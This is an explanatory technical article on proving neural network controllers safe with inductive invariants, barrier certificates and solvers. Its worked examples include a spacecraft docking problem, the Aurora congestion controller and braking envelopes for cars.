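# Finding invariants to verify neural network controllers: what people propose and what solvers check

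## What an invariant proves about a neural controller

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical or computer system and outputs the next action. Engineers train such networks to steer robots, vehicles and industrial equipment, often because the system is too complicated to write a good control law by hand. Even a network that performs well in millions of simulated runs can drive the system into a forbidden state from an untested starting point, and a continuous system has infinitely many starting points. Formal verification instead gives a mathematical proof that covers every run. For a controller that may run indefinitely, the standard proof uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones, and that the system cannot leave.

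No program can find such a set in every case. In practice, a person, a search procedure or a trained model proposes one, and a solver checks it.

### The closed loop as a transition system

The network and its environment form a loop. At each step, the controller takes the state x as input and outputs an action u = N(x), where N is the function the network computes. The environment then moves to a new state x′ = f(x, u), which becomes the network's next input. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines a neural-network control system as the pair of functions N and f, so one step of the loop is the map x′ = f(x, N(x)).

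Verification tools usually work with logical formulas, so Zhou and Tripakis (2023) write the loop as a transition system in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. The formula Init holds for the states in which a run may start, and the formula Next holds for a pair (x, x′) when the system can move from x to x′ in one step. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which the first state satisfies Init and every consecutive pair satisfies Next. A state is reachable if some run passes through it. Next has one part for the network, u = N(x), and one for the environment. The environment's part may allow several new states after the same action, so the model can include noise. In one of their examples, an object in a maze moves anywhere between half and all of the distance that the network commands.

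A system whose state is a single number shows most of what matters:

x′ = 1.5x + u, with u = clip(−x, −1, 1)

Without control, the state x grows by half at every step. The controller counters this with an action u = −x, limited to a magnitude of 1. Two ReLU neurons, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, compute this action as u = ReLU(−x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1. The formula is an instance of an identity that Korda (2021) uses in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* to turn control laws with a maximum force into small networks. Runs start anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.5, and the safe states are those with |x| ≤ 3. For |x| ≤ 1, the next state is x′ = 0.5x, so the state shrinks toward zero. Above 1, the control action stays at its limit and x′ = 1.5x − 1. At x = 2 the growth and the control action cancel, so the state stays there, and from any larger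 value it grows without bound. Negative states behave symmetrically.

A safety property states that the system never reaches a bad state, and a liveness property states that it eventually reaches a good one. Temporal logic has an operator for each, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains the notation for roboticists. For the toy system, "always |x| ≤ 3" is a safety property and "eventually |x| ≤ 0.01" is a liveness property. The two need different proofs because a finite stretch of a run can violate a safety property but not a liveness property of this kind, since the system may still reach the good state later.

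Examining the network alone settles neither. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether the network picks an unsafe action in a given state, from multi-step verification, which follows the loop over time. The survey warns that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run. The toy controller pushes towards zero from every nonzero state, yet a run that started at 2.5 would go to 2.75 and then to 3.125, which is outside the safe set.

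### Three conditions for runs of any length

Let Inv be a candidate, meaning a proposed invariant that nobody has checked yet. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- the start condition, Init(x) ⟹ Inv(x): every initial state lies in the set;
- the inductiveness condition, Inv(x) ∧ Next(x, x′) ⟹ Inv(x′): no single step leads out of the set;
- the safety condition, Inv(x) ⟹ Safe(x): the set contains no bad state.

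In any run x₀, x₁, x₂, and so on, x₀ is in the set by the start condition. If a state of the run is in the set, the next one is too, by inductiveness. By mathematical induction, every state of the run is therefore in the set, and by the safety condition, every state is safe. The proof covers runs of any length even though each formula involves at most one step, which makes the method attractive for a controller with no fixed stopping time.

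In the toy system, the safe set |x| ≤ 3 is not inductive, because one step takes the safe state 3 to 3.5. The system is still safe, since every run starts within 0.5 of zero and halves its distance at each step. The safety property is true but too weak to support its own proof by induction, so the proof needs a smaller set, |x| ≤ c. Because x′ increases with x, this set maps into itself exactly when its endpoint c does not move outwards. For c up to 1, the endpoint moves to 0.5c, which is inside the set. For larger c, it moves to 1.5c − 1, which is at most c only when c ≤ 2. The set must also contain the starting states, so c must be at least 0.5. Every c from 0.5 to 2 therefore gives a valid invariant, and a person can prove safety by guessing 1.3, without working out the reachable states exactly.

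The main alternative is reachability analysis, in which a tool computes a set that encloses all the states the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on up to a chosen horizon. Zhou and Tripakis point out that most earlier work on neural controllers took this route. They found that one such tool, NNV, needed only a few seconds for 50 steps of a maze controller with two layers of 1,024 neurons. But a proof for 50 steps does not cover later steps. The computed sets also tend to grow, and in some of their tests NNV and another tool, JuliaReach, could not verify safety because the sets were too large.

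The toy system shows the growth. Suppose a crude tool keeps separate intervals for x and u and ignores that u depends on x. If both start between −0.5 and 0.5, it bounds x′ within 1.25 of zero, when the true bound is 0.25. Its bounds for the next two steps are 2.875 and 5.3125, so it reports a possible violation after three steps even though x is only shrinking toward zero. Serious tools track the dependence far better, but Marzari and colleagues still describe the loss of precision over long horizons as a basic limit of the approach. However, if a newly computed set falls inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is an inductive invariant, and the analysis has proved safety for all time.

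### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers usually describe an invariant using a function of the state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) gives the general pattern. A proof rule lists inequalities, and any function that satisfies them is called a certificate and proves the property.

A barrier certificate proves safety. In discrete time it is a function B such that

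- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

These are the same three conditions, applied to the set where B is zero or negative. For the toy system, B(x) = x² − 4 works, and its set is |x| ≤ 2. A common stronger rule requires B(x′) ≤ B(x) for all states, including states outside the set. The same B fails that rule because at x = 3 it rises from 5 to 8.25. A certificate may therefore fail simply because the rule is stricter than safety requires.

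In continuous time, the system has a velocity ẋ = f(x, N(x)) instead of a next state, so the last inequality becomes ∇B(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes along the system's path, so a path that touches the border of the set must turn back inwards.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a goal state, here 0. Engineers often think of V as stored energy that drains away. V is continuous, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and it decreases along every path, meaning that V(x′) − V(x) < 0 in discrete time and ∇V(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0 in continuous time, for every x other than 0. When these inequalities hold on a closed, bounded region that the system cannot leave, every run in the region converges to the goal.

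Korda uses a version that sets how fast V must fall, requiring V(x) ≥ 0 and V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −‖x‖². Adding up the second inequality along a run gives ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … ≤ V(x₀). Because this sum is bounded, its terms must shrink to zero, and so must the state. In the toy system, V(x) = (4/3)x² falls by exactly x² at each step as long as |x| ≤ 1. For a run from 0.5, the squares add up to 1/3, which is V(0.5). This proves the liveness property that the run eventually comes within 0.01 of zero, which it does at the sixth step. A barrier certificate could not prove this, because a system that stayed at 0.5 forever would satisfy the certificate's conditions too. No Lyapunov function covers the whole line, because a run that starts at 2 stays at 2, but the proof holds on |x| ≤ 1 because that set is inductive.

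### What sat, unsat and timeout mean

Each condition becomes a query to a program. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether some choice of numbers makes a logical formula true. A neural-network verifier proves bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Users normally negate the condition and ask for a counterexample. To check inductiveness, they ask for a pair of states x and x′ where Inv(x) and Next(x, x′) hold but Inv(x′) does not.

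An "unsat" answer means that no such pair exists, so the condition holds for every state. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, a page in the documentation of the solver cvc5, some solvers can also produce a proof of an unsat answer, which others can check independently.

"Sat" means that the solver has found a pair, and the user can ask for its values. For the candidate |x| ≤ 3, it might return x = 3 and x′ = 3.5. Such a state x is a counterexample to induction. It refutes the candidate but does not show that the controller is unsafe, because no run from |x| ≤ 0.5 reaches 3.

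A timeout, or the answer "unknown", does not show whether a candidate invariant is inductive. Zhou and Tripakis gave the solver Z3 the full inductiveness query for one candidate and nine maze controllers of increasing size. Z3 took 52 seconds for two layers of 32 neurons and 20 minutes for two layers of 56, and it gave no answer within an hour for any of the five larger networks. When they split the query into smaller ones, they found that the candidate was inductive for four of those five networks and not for the fifth.

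The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The paper also describes a rounding problem in earlier editions, which accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. This can happen with borderline cases such as the toy candidate |x| ≤ 2. It is inductive, but if a tool lets x be 2.0001, the next state is 2.00015 and the query changes from unsat to sat. Since 2026, a counterexample has to meet the original constraints exactly before it can overturn another tool's proof.

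### Why no program finds every invariant

Schilling and Zimmermann recall that, for a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether some input from one polyhedron (a region with flat faces) leads to an output in another is NP-complete. A program can always answer this question, though it may take a very long time. They show that when the controller runs in a loop, whether it can ever bring about a bad state is undecidable, which means that no program answers the question correctly for every system.

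Schilling and Zimmermann's proof makes the controller simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program with two whole-number counters and instructions to add one, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Researchers have known since the 1960s that no algorithm can tell in general whether such a machine stops. The proof constructs a network with three inputs, for the current line number and the two counters, and three outputs for their new values. One pass through the network executes one instruction. The environment only feeds the outputs back as the next state, and the "bad" states are those at the line marked STOP. An algorithm that decided safety for all such loops would therefore decide, for any two-counter machine, whether it stops. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state are enough for this proof. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide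 stability either, meaning whether every run of a linear system under a ReLU controller settles at zero.

For any set-description language in which a program can always check the three conditions, some safe controllers have no invariant in that language. If every safe loop had one, a program could simulate the loop from its single initial state and, in parallel, check every candidate invariant in turn. Either the simulation would reach a bad state or some candidate would pass, so the program would always determine whether the loop is safe. This would contradict the undecidability of safety.

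The Monniaux problem, named after the computer scientist David Monniaux, is to decide whether a given family of sets contains an invariant that proves a given program safe. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, proved it undecidable for finite unions of polyhedra, even when the program only applies linear maps. No algorithm can therefore always tell in advance whether a search among such sets is worth starting. One of their examples shows how much depends on the family. A point on the unit circle rotates at each step by an angle that never brings it back to where it started. The circle x² + y² = 1 is an invariant, but the only invariant among finite unions of polyhedra is the entire plane, which doesn't exclude any unsafe states.

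The question of whether a single polyhedron can serve as an invariant stayed open until September 2026, when *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proved it undecidable for programs with six numerical variables and only linear arithmetic. Monniaux too encodes a counter machine, and he adds variables that force the system's reachable states to lie along a parabola. Every system he builds is safe. If the machine stops, the run visits finitely many points, and suitable polyhedra can enclose them. If it runs forever, a polyhedron that contains infinitely many points of the parabola must also contain a straight ray that eventually drops below it, and from there the system's rules lead to the bad state. A polyhedral proof of safety therefore exists exactly when the machine stops. Monniaux had begun this line of work years before, "hoping to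 vindicate forty years of research on heuristics", and this result does so for the single-polyhedron question.

Listing all candidates and checking each one will still find a polyhedral invariant if one exists, but the search never ends if there is none. The problem becomes decidable once somebody fixes a template, which is the form of the invariant with a few numbers left blank. For example, |x| ≤ c is a template with one blank, and for the toy system c can be anything from 0.5 to 2. Monniaux adds that the general algorithms for filling in the blanks do not scale, so even with a template, practitioners turn to other methods.

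### Free guesses and a sound check

Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. For a ReLU network, a linear environment and a polyhedral candidate, a solver can in principle always decide whether each of the three conditions holds. The field therefore separates proposing invariants from checking them. The proposer doesn't have to be reliable, so it can be an engineer with a hunch or a network trained on simulated runs. Abate describes pairing an "imprecise Learner" with a formal verifier. The learner fits a certificate to a finite sample of states, and the verifier tests it on all of them. When failed checks guide the next guess, this becomes counterexample-guided synthesis. Abate remarks that it works surprisingly often.

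In the toy system, each kind of wrong guess fails a different condition. The set |x| ≤ 0.4 leaves out the initial state 0.5. The set |x| ≤ 2.5 contains 2.5 but not 2.75, the state that follows it. The whole number line contains every initial state and no step leaves it, but it includes unsafe states. None of these guesses can lead to a false proof, but a bad guess does waste solver time, and for a large network the solver may run for an hour without reaching a verdict.

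The check catches errors only in the candidate invariant. A person writes Init, Next and Safe, and the solver does not check whether they match the real system. If the real system's growth factor is 1.6 per step rather than the model's 1.5, the state 2 moves to 2.2, so |x| ≤ 2 is not an invariant of the real system. The solver still returns unsat because it checks only the model.

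## Writing down the environment and the property

A proof starts with an informal requirement, such as "the spacecraft should dock without going too fast". A person has to turn that requirement into a specification, which consists of the initial states, an environment model and the property to prove.

Because Next may allow several new states, it can also represent an engineer's uncertainty about the environment. If nobody knows whether the toy system grows by a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, Next can allow any factor from 1.4 to 1.6, and a different one at every step. For c above 1, the endpoint of the candidate |x| ≤ c then moves to at most 1.6c − 1, which stays within c only when c ≤ 5/3. The guess 1.3 still gives an invariant. The engineer loses the candidates with c above 5/3, but the proof now covers every system whose growth factor stays between 1.4 and 1.6.

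### A docking spacecraft in four numbers

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, study a docking problem they developed with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force. One spacecraft, the deputy, has to fly to another, the chief, and both move in the same plane. The coordinates are centred on the chief, so the state consists of four numbers: the deputy's position (x, y) in metres and velocity (ẋ, ẏ) in metres per second. The controller reads the state and outputs two thrust forces, Fx and Fy.

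Both craft orbit the Earth, and the coordinates turn with the chief. The environment model is a linear approximation of their relative motion, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fx/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + Fy/m

Here m is the deputy's mass, 12 kg, and n is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second, or about 102 minutes per orbit. Without the terms in n, the equations would set acceleration equal to force divided by mass. The equations are linear, so if thrust is constant during a time step, an exact formula gives each new state value as a weighted sum of the old values and the forces. A neural-network verifier can handle such sums directly. The formula gives the state only at the end of each step, so a proof based on it does not cover the times in between.

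The wish has a liveness part and a safety part. The deputy must eventually enter the docking region, a circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. It must also always obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

The limit is 0.51 m/s at a distance of 150 m and 0.21 m/s at 5 m.

The choice of coordinates affects how hard the model is to verify. Mandal and colleagues also tried polar coordinates, where the distance to the chief is a single variable r and "the craft has come closer" is simply r′ < r. But they found no ready-made formula for the next state in polar form, and converting the existing one made it highly nonlinear. They tried a tool that approximates such formulas with linear ones, but the results were too complex to verify. They returned to x and y and measured distance as |x| + |y|, the Manhattan distance, which a verifier can handle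 easily. The Manhattan distance can fall while the true distance rises. For example, a move from (3, 4) to (0, 6) lowers the Manhattan distance from 7 to 6 but raises the true distance from 5 to 6.

### Which way each approximation must err

The formulas for the docking circle and the speed limit both contain squared terms. Mandal and colleagues used Marabou, a neural-network verifier that works with piecewise-linear conditions, so they replaced both curves with straight-edged shapes. This kind of replacement is safe only if it makes the property harder to satisfy.

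For the docking circle, they chose a square with sides of 0.7 m (|x| ≤ 0.35 and |y| ≤ 0.35). Its corners are 0.495 m from the chief, so the square fits inside the circle, and a craft that reaches the square has docked. A square with sides of 1 m would enclose the circle, so a craft could count as docked at a corner, which is 0.7 m from the chief and outside the circle. The smaller square covers 62% of the circle, so a controller that always docked in the remaining part would fail the check, which would waste effort but could not produce a false proof.

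For the speed limit, the unsafe region has to grow. Mandal and colleagues estimate the length of a vector by projecting it onto 400 evenly spaced directions and taking the largest result. No projection is longer than the vector itself, so this estimate, under(v), is never too high. Neighbouring directions are 0.9° apart, so one of them is always within 0.45° of the vector, and under(v) is at least cos(0.45°) times the true length. Dividing by that cosine gives a second estimate, over(v), which is never too low. A state then counts as unsafe if

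over(ẋ, ẏ) > 0.2 + 2n · under(x, y)

This inequality uses an overestimate of the speed and an underestimate of the distance, which also lowers the permitted speed. Every state that breaks the real limit therefore satisfies the inequality. If the overestimate and underestimate were swapped, a craft slightly above the limit could pass as safe.

With 400 directions, the estimates are off by at most 0.003%. At 5 m from the chief, this error tightens the limit by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. With eight directions, the error could reach 8%, and a craft flying at a permitted 0.2 m/s might count as speeding. More directions give a better estimate but a larger formula for the verifier.

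The same reasoning applies to the other parts of a specification. In a safety proof, the engineer may add initial states, possible steps and unsafe states, but may not leave any out. In a liveness proof, the engineer may add initial states and steps and may shrink the goal, but may not enlarge it. A permitted error can make a proof fail or produce a spurious counterexample, one that the real system could never follow.

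Mandal and colleagues also simplified the problem by starting the deputy at most 5 m from the chief, instead of up to 150 m as in the original benchmark. A proof for this smaller region does not cover a craft that starts 100 m away. They acknowledge this and describe the return to larger distances as ongoing research.

### The Aurora congestion controller

The docking problem comes with equations of motion, but nobody can write down such equations for the internet. Aurora is a neural controller that decides how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast makes the network delay or lose packets, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) wrote a specification for Aurora and checked it with whiRL, their tool for turning such specifications into queries for Marabou.

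Aurora reads three measurements for each of its last ten rate changes, so it has 30 inputs:

- the latency gradient g, which shows whether delays are rising or falling;
- the latency ratio l, which is the measured delay divided by the smallest delay so far;
- the sending ratio r, which is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive. A value of 1 means that nothing is missing, and 2 means that only half the packets arrive.

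*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes the rest of the network as one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero keeps it the same. Marabou did not support the original Aurora's smooth activation function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The whiRL results are about this retrained network, which performed about as well as the original.

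In the specification, a state s is a set of 30 input values, and N(s) is the network's output. Every state is an initial state because changes in routes and other traffic may put the controller in any situation. The environment model mainly requires that the history shift by one place at each step, so the nine newest entries of s reappear in the next state s′, followed by a new one. It hardly restricts how the internet responds to a rate change. Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately made the model permissive, so it includes every step that can happen and probably many that cannot. A proof for this model therefore also holds for the real system, but a counterexample may be spurious.

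The properties refer to two kinds of network conditions. In both, delays are low and steady, so every |g| is at most 0.01 and every l is between 1 and 1.01. Conditions are "excellent" if also every r = 1, and there is "heavy loss" if every r ≥ 2. Low delays can occur together with heavy loss when the buffers along the route are small, because packets that do not fit are dropped instead of waiting. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". They state four properties, each with a formula for the states that count against it:

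1. Under excellent conditions, Aurora eventually changes its rate. Against it: excellent(s) ∧ N(s) = 0.
2. Under excellent conditions, Aurora eventually raises its rate. Against it: excellent(s) ∧ N(s) ≤ 0.
3. Under heavy loss, Aurora lowers its rate immediately. Against it: loss(s) ∧ N(s) ≥ 0.
4. Under heavy loss, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. Against it: loss(s) ∧ N(s) ≥ 0.

Properties 3 and 4 have the same formula. A single such state violates property 3, which is a safety property, but only an endless series of such states violates property 4, which is a liveness property.

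The first version of whiRL searched for violations up to a fixed number of steps, k. For the "eventually" properties, it looked for a sequence of states that all count against the property and that returns to an earlier state, so that the system could repeat the loop forever. It refuted property 2 with k = 2 by showing that, under excellent conditions, Aurora could keep lowering its rate until it reached the minimum. It refuted property 3 with a single state. It found no violation of property 1 up to k = 10 and none of property 4 up to k = 8. For property 4, the searches at k = 9 and k = 10 timed out after 24 hours. Because the searches were bounded, they did not prove properties 1 and 4.

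### The two liveness proofs

Amir and colleagues extended the tool to whiRL 2.0, which can also prove properties. It uses k-induction, a kind of proof that looks at k consecutive steps in place of one. For a liveness property, let Against(s) be the formula from the list above. The tool asks for states s₁ to sₖ such that

Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Against(s₁) ∧ … ∧ Against(sₖ)

The series may start in any state. If the answer is unsat, no run contains k states in a row that count against the property. For example, heavy loss could then never last for k states without a decrease in the rate. If the answer is sat, the result is inconclusive, because the series might stop soon afterwards. The tool then tries a larger k. Between attempts, it searches for real violations as the first version did.

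Amir and colleagues report two proofs. The first, that excellent conditions eventually lead to an increase in the rate, needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second, that poor conditions eventually lead to a decrease, needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. If the second result were right, Aurora would lower its rate at least once in any five consecutive states with heavy loss.

### Which result was wrong

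Three years later, in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) encoded the four properties again for their own tool, Reinfier. Their results matched those they listed for whiRL on the first three properties, but they found property 4 to be false, where they listed whiRL's result as "proven". They report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake, and they attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property without saying which part was wrong.

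| Property | Eliyahu and colleagues (whiRL) | Amir and colleagues (whiRL 2.0) | Yang and colleagues (Reinfier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Excellent: eventually change | no violation up to k = 10 | not listed | proved |
| 2. Excellent: eventually raise | refuted, k = 2 | proved, k = 2 | refuted |
| 3. Heavy loss: lower immediately | refuted, k = 1 | not listed | refuted |
| 4. Heavy loss: eventually lower | no violation up to k = 8 | proved, k = 5 | refuted |

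Yang and colleagues do not distinguish between the two versions of whiRL, but the original papers do. The first version never proved property 4. The only published proof, which took 4.5 hours, is from whiRL 2.0, where the property is number 2. The first version found no violation, but that result is also in doubt because Yang and colleagues refer to a mistake in the whiRL "papers" and cite the first one.

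The table contains a second conflict, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss. The first version of whiRL refuted property 2, yet Amir and colleagues report a proof of it "as formulated in" the first paper. The two results cannot both be right for the same network and model, because a cycle of states can be repeated to any length, so the k-induction query would be sat for every k. The papers do not settle the conflict, but a property may have been mislabelled. In slides for a talk in October 2021, Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately, and the proof with k = 2 may be of "eventual change".

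Reinfier's own result for property 4 is also limited. In Yang and colleagues' liveness formula, a counterexample is a series of k different states, none of them good. This refutes the claim that Aurora lowers its rate within k steps, but Aurora might still lower it later. With k = 1, the formula is the same as the one for property 3. Yang and colleagues also searched for the amount of loss above which properties 3 and 4 each hold. They found the same threshold for both, a sending ratio of 50.11, at which about 98% of packets are missing. The two thresholds would match if a single step had decided both searches. The strongest evidence against the whiRL 2.0 proof is therefore the confirmation from the whiRL team.

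### Checking a specification before trusting the proof

The most direct check is for a second person to encode the property from the description in words, not from the first person's code. Yang and colleagues designed a short Python-like language for this purpose, with separate blocks for the assumptions and the expected result. They argue that the error in whiRL shows the value of a concise notation. Reinfier can also pass a query to several verifiers, which guards against bugs in any one of them, but if the encoding is wrong, they will all check the wrong property.

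When two encodings give different results, an engineer can usually tell which one is wrong from the counterexample, by running the network on each state in it and checking that each state can follow the one before. This is quick and needs no solver.

The second person should also compare the formula with the wording. Pensieve, another system that Amir and colleagues studied, chooses the resolution of streamed video. They describe one property as requiring Pensieve to lower the resolution when downloads are slow, but their formula requires only that at least one of the five lower resolutions scores higher than the top one. A controller that always picked the second-highest resolution would pass. They also fixed the download time at values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so their proof does not cover the values in between.

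A property of the form "whenever A, then B" is vacuously true if A can never happen, and the solver then returns unsat for any controller. For instance, if the query mistakenly required both r ≤ 1 and r ≥ 2, property 4 would appear to hold. To test for this, the engineer removes the requirement on the network's output from the query and runs it again. The solver should now return sat, because heavy loss on its own is possible.

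Pensieve's state includes the number of video chunks left to download, which falls at every step, so no state ever occurs twice. A search for cycles would find none, however badly the network behaved. Eliyahu and colleagues noticed this and instead asked whether Pensieve could keep making bad choices for a fixed number of steps.

Engineers can also replace the network with a controller known to be bad and check that it fails. For Aurora, a network that always outputs 1 never lowers the rate, so property 4 must fail. In the docking problem, a controller that never fires its thrusters must fail the liveness property. If the deputy is at rest at x = 0 and y = 3, both accelerations in the model are zero, so it stays there forever. A constant thrust of 1 newton is enough to break the speed limit near the chief, because it accelerates the craft from rest to 0.25 m/s in three seconds.

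Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora at several points during training and found that properties 1 and 4 already seemed to hold after the first of seven training episodes, while the other two never did. They suggested that the network had learned these properties quickly because the reward heavily penalised certain failures. The faulty encoding could also explain the result for property 4. Running the same query on an untrained network would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

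A bad controller that passes can also reveal a missing property. DeepRM is a neural controller that assigns computing jobs to a cluster. One property requires that it not wait when the cluster is free and small jobs are in the queue, and whiRL proved that this holds. Amir and colleagues later proved that, when all the jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM ranks starting the second one above waiting, even if the cluster is full. A controller that never waits always satisfies the first property, so the specification also needs a property that requires waiting when the cluster is full.

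To test the environment model, the engineer records steps from a simulator or the real system and checks that each one satisfies Next. If a step does not, the model leaves out something that can happen, and a proof based on it may be false. With an exact formula like the one for docking, the engineer can also check, for example, that a time step of zero leaves the state unchanged. Mandal and colleagues simulated runs from random starting points, and the property they had verified held in all of them. A simulator that uses the same equations as the proof cannot reveal an error in those equations, so the engineer also needs measurements from the real system or a simulator that somebody else built.

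## Proposing an invariant by hand or as a template

Once the specification is ready, somebody has to propose an invariant. An engineer who understands the system well can often write one as a formula. If they know only the invariant's likely shape, they can write a template and let a program fill in the numbers.

### A car that must stop within 100 metres

A car drives along a straight road and never drives backwards. Its state is its position p in metres and its speed v in metres per second. It must not pass p = 100, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second.

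The safety property p ≤ 100 is not inductive. At p = 99 and v = 20 the car is still safe, but it needs 40 m to stop, so it would come to rest at p = 139. An invariant must exclude every such state.

Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for a theorem prover, derive the missing condition from the equations of motion. A car that brakes at rate B stops after v/B seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2B) metres. With B = 5, the car can still stop in time exactly when

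p + v²/10 ≤ 100

The left-hand side is the point where the car would stop if it braked fully from now on. At acceleration a, this stopping point moves at the rate v(1 + a/5). Under full braking, a = −5 and the point does not move. It moves forward at speed v if the car coasts and faster if the car accelerates. The set is therefore an invariant if the controller brakes fully whenever the stopping point reaches 100. The set contains no unsafe state, because v²/10 is never negative.

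The human insight is to ask where the car can still stop instead of where it is now. A program can sometimes reach the same condition from the equations alone. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) computes a safe region for a train that must stop before a point e, and its main condition reduces to p + v²/(2B) < e. (The paper's simplified version has a plus sign in front of v²/2B where the full formula implies a minus.)

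### Controllers that act at intervals

The argument so far depends on the controller being able to brake at the exact moment when the stopping point reaches 100. A real controller measures the state and acts at intervals, and the car keeps its last acceleration in between. Suppose the controller acts at least every 0.5 seconds and the car can accelerate by up to 2 m/s². At p = 59 and v = 20, the stopping point is 99, which is 1 m short of 100. If the controller accelerates at the full 2 m/s², half a second later the car is at 69.25 m and travelling at 21 m/s, and its stopping point is 113.35.

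Quesel and colleagues correct for this by working out the position and speed after a full interval of ε seconds at the highest acceleration A, and then applying the braking formula to the result. With S for the position limit, accelerating is safe if

p + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ S

For the car, this becomes p + v²/10 + 0.7v + 0.35 ≤ 100. At 20 m/s the correction is 14.35 m, so the car may accelerate only up to p = 45.65. Quesel and colleagues warn against using a fixed safety margin because the correction grows with speed and no constant is large enough for every car.

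The invariant is still p + v²/10 ≤ 100. The correction changes only what the controller may do inside it. A rule that gives the permitted actions in each state is a control envelope, and one for the car is:

- the controller may always brake fully;
- it may choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s² if p + v²/10 + 0.7v + 0.35 ≤ 100;
- it may leave a stationary car where it is.

A safety proof for the envelope covers every controller that obeys it. This envelope is stricter than necessary because it treats coasting as full acceleration. At p = 48 and v = 20, it forbids half a second of coasting, even though that would be safe, moving the stopping point from 88 to 98. A more permissive envelope uses the chosen acceleration in place of A and adds a separate case for cars that stop during the interval.

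### From a hand proof to a check on the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses such proofs for neural controllers through a four-step method called VerSAILLE.

1. An engineer writes the envelope and the physics as a hybrid program, which is a program that can contain differential equations. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for such programs, in which [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of program α. The engineer proves Init → [(envelope; physics)\*] Safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, where the star means any number of repetitions. The engineer can supply the loop invariant, which for the car is p + v²/10 ≤ 100 together with v ≥ 0.
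2. A method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula, Allowed(x, u), which holds when the envelope permits action u in state x.
3. A neural-network verifier searches for a state x where Inv(x) holds but Allowed(x, N(x)) does not.
4. If the answer is unsat, the network behaves like one of the controllers that the envelope permits, and the safety proof carries over to it.

This splits the inductiveness condition in two. The dL proof shows that permitted actions never lead out of the invariant, and the verifier shows that the network takes only permitted actions inside it. The verifier analyses a single pass through the network and doesn't need to model the physics. The result still covers runs of any length, including the time between control actions, which the step-by-step formula for the docking spacecraft left out. If the engineers retrain the network, they repeat only the last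 two steps.

The envelope can also come from the control literature or from a synthesis program such as the one in *CESAR* (2023). That program starts with a region known to be safe and adds states from which the controller can reach that region by holding a single action for a while, staying safe throughout.

A "sat" answer shows that the network leaves the envelope, but if the envelope is too strict, like the one for coasting cars, the network's action may be harmless. An "unsat" answer may cover only part of the state space. Engineers usually train a network on limited ranges of speeds and distances, so Teuber and colleagues add a test to the physics that ends any run that leaves these ranges. Quesel and colleagues warn that a proof does not cover the runs such tests remove.

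### Curved conditions and linear verifiers

The formula for stopping distance contains v², but neural-network verifiers such as Marabou accept only linear conditions. For the docking spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues replaced each curve with a straight-edged shape and accepted the loss of precision. Teuber and colleagues developed an algorithm, Mosaic, that keeps the exact curve and uses straight-edged approximations only to guide the search.

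Their main example is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the state consists of the gap d and the closing speed w. The invariant is again a braking condition: d > 0 and d ≥ w²/(2B). In the experiments B = 100, so the second part is d ≥ w²/200. Mosaic proceeds as follows:

1. It adds linear approximations to the query. For closing speeds from 0 to 100, for example, the curved condition holds if w ≤ 50 and d ≥ 12.5, or if w > 50 and d ≥ 50. The curved condition itself stays in the query.
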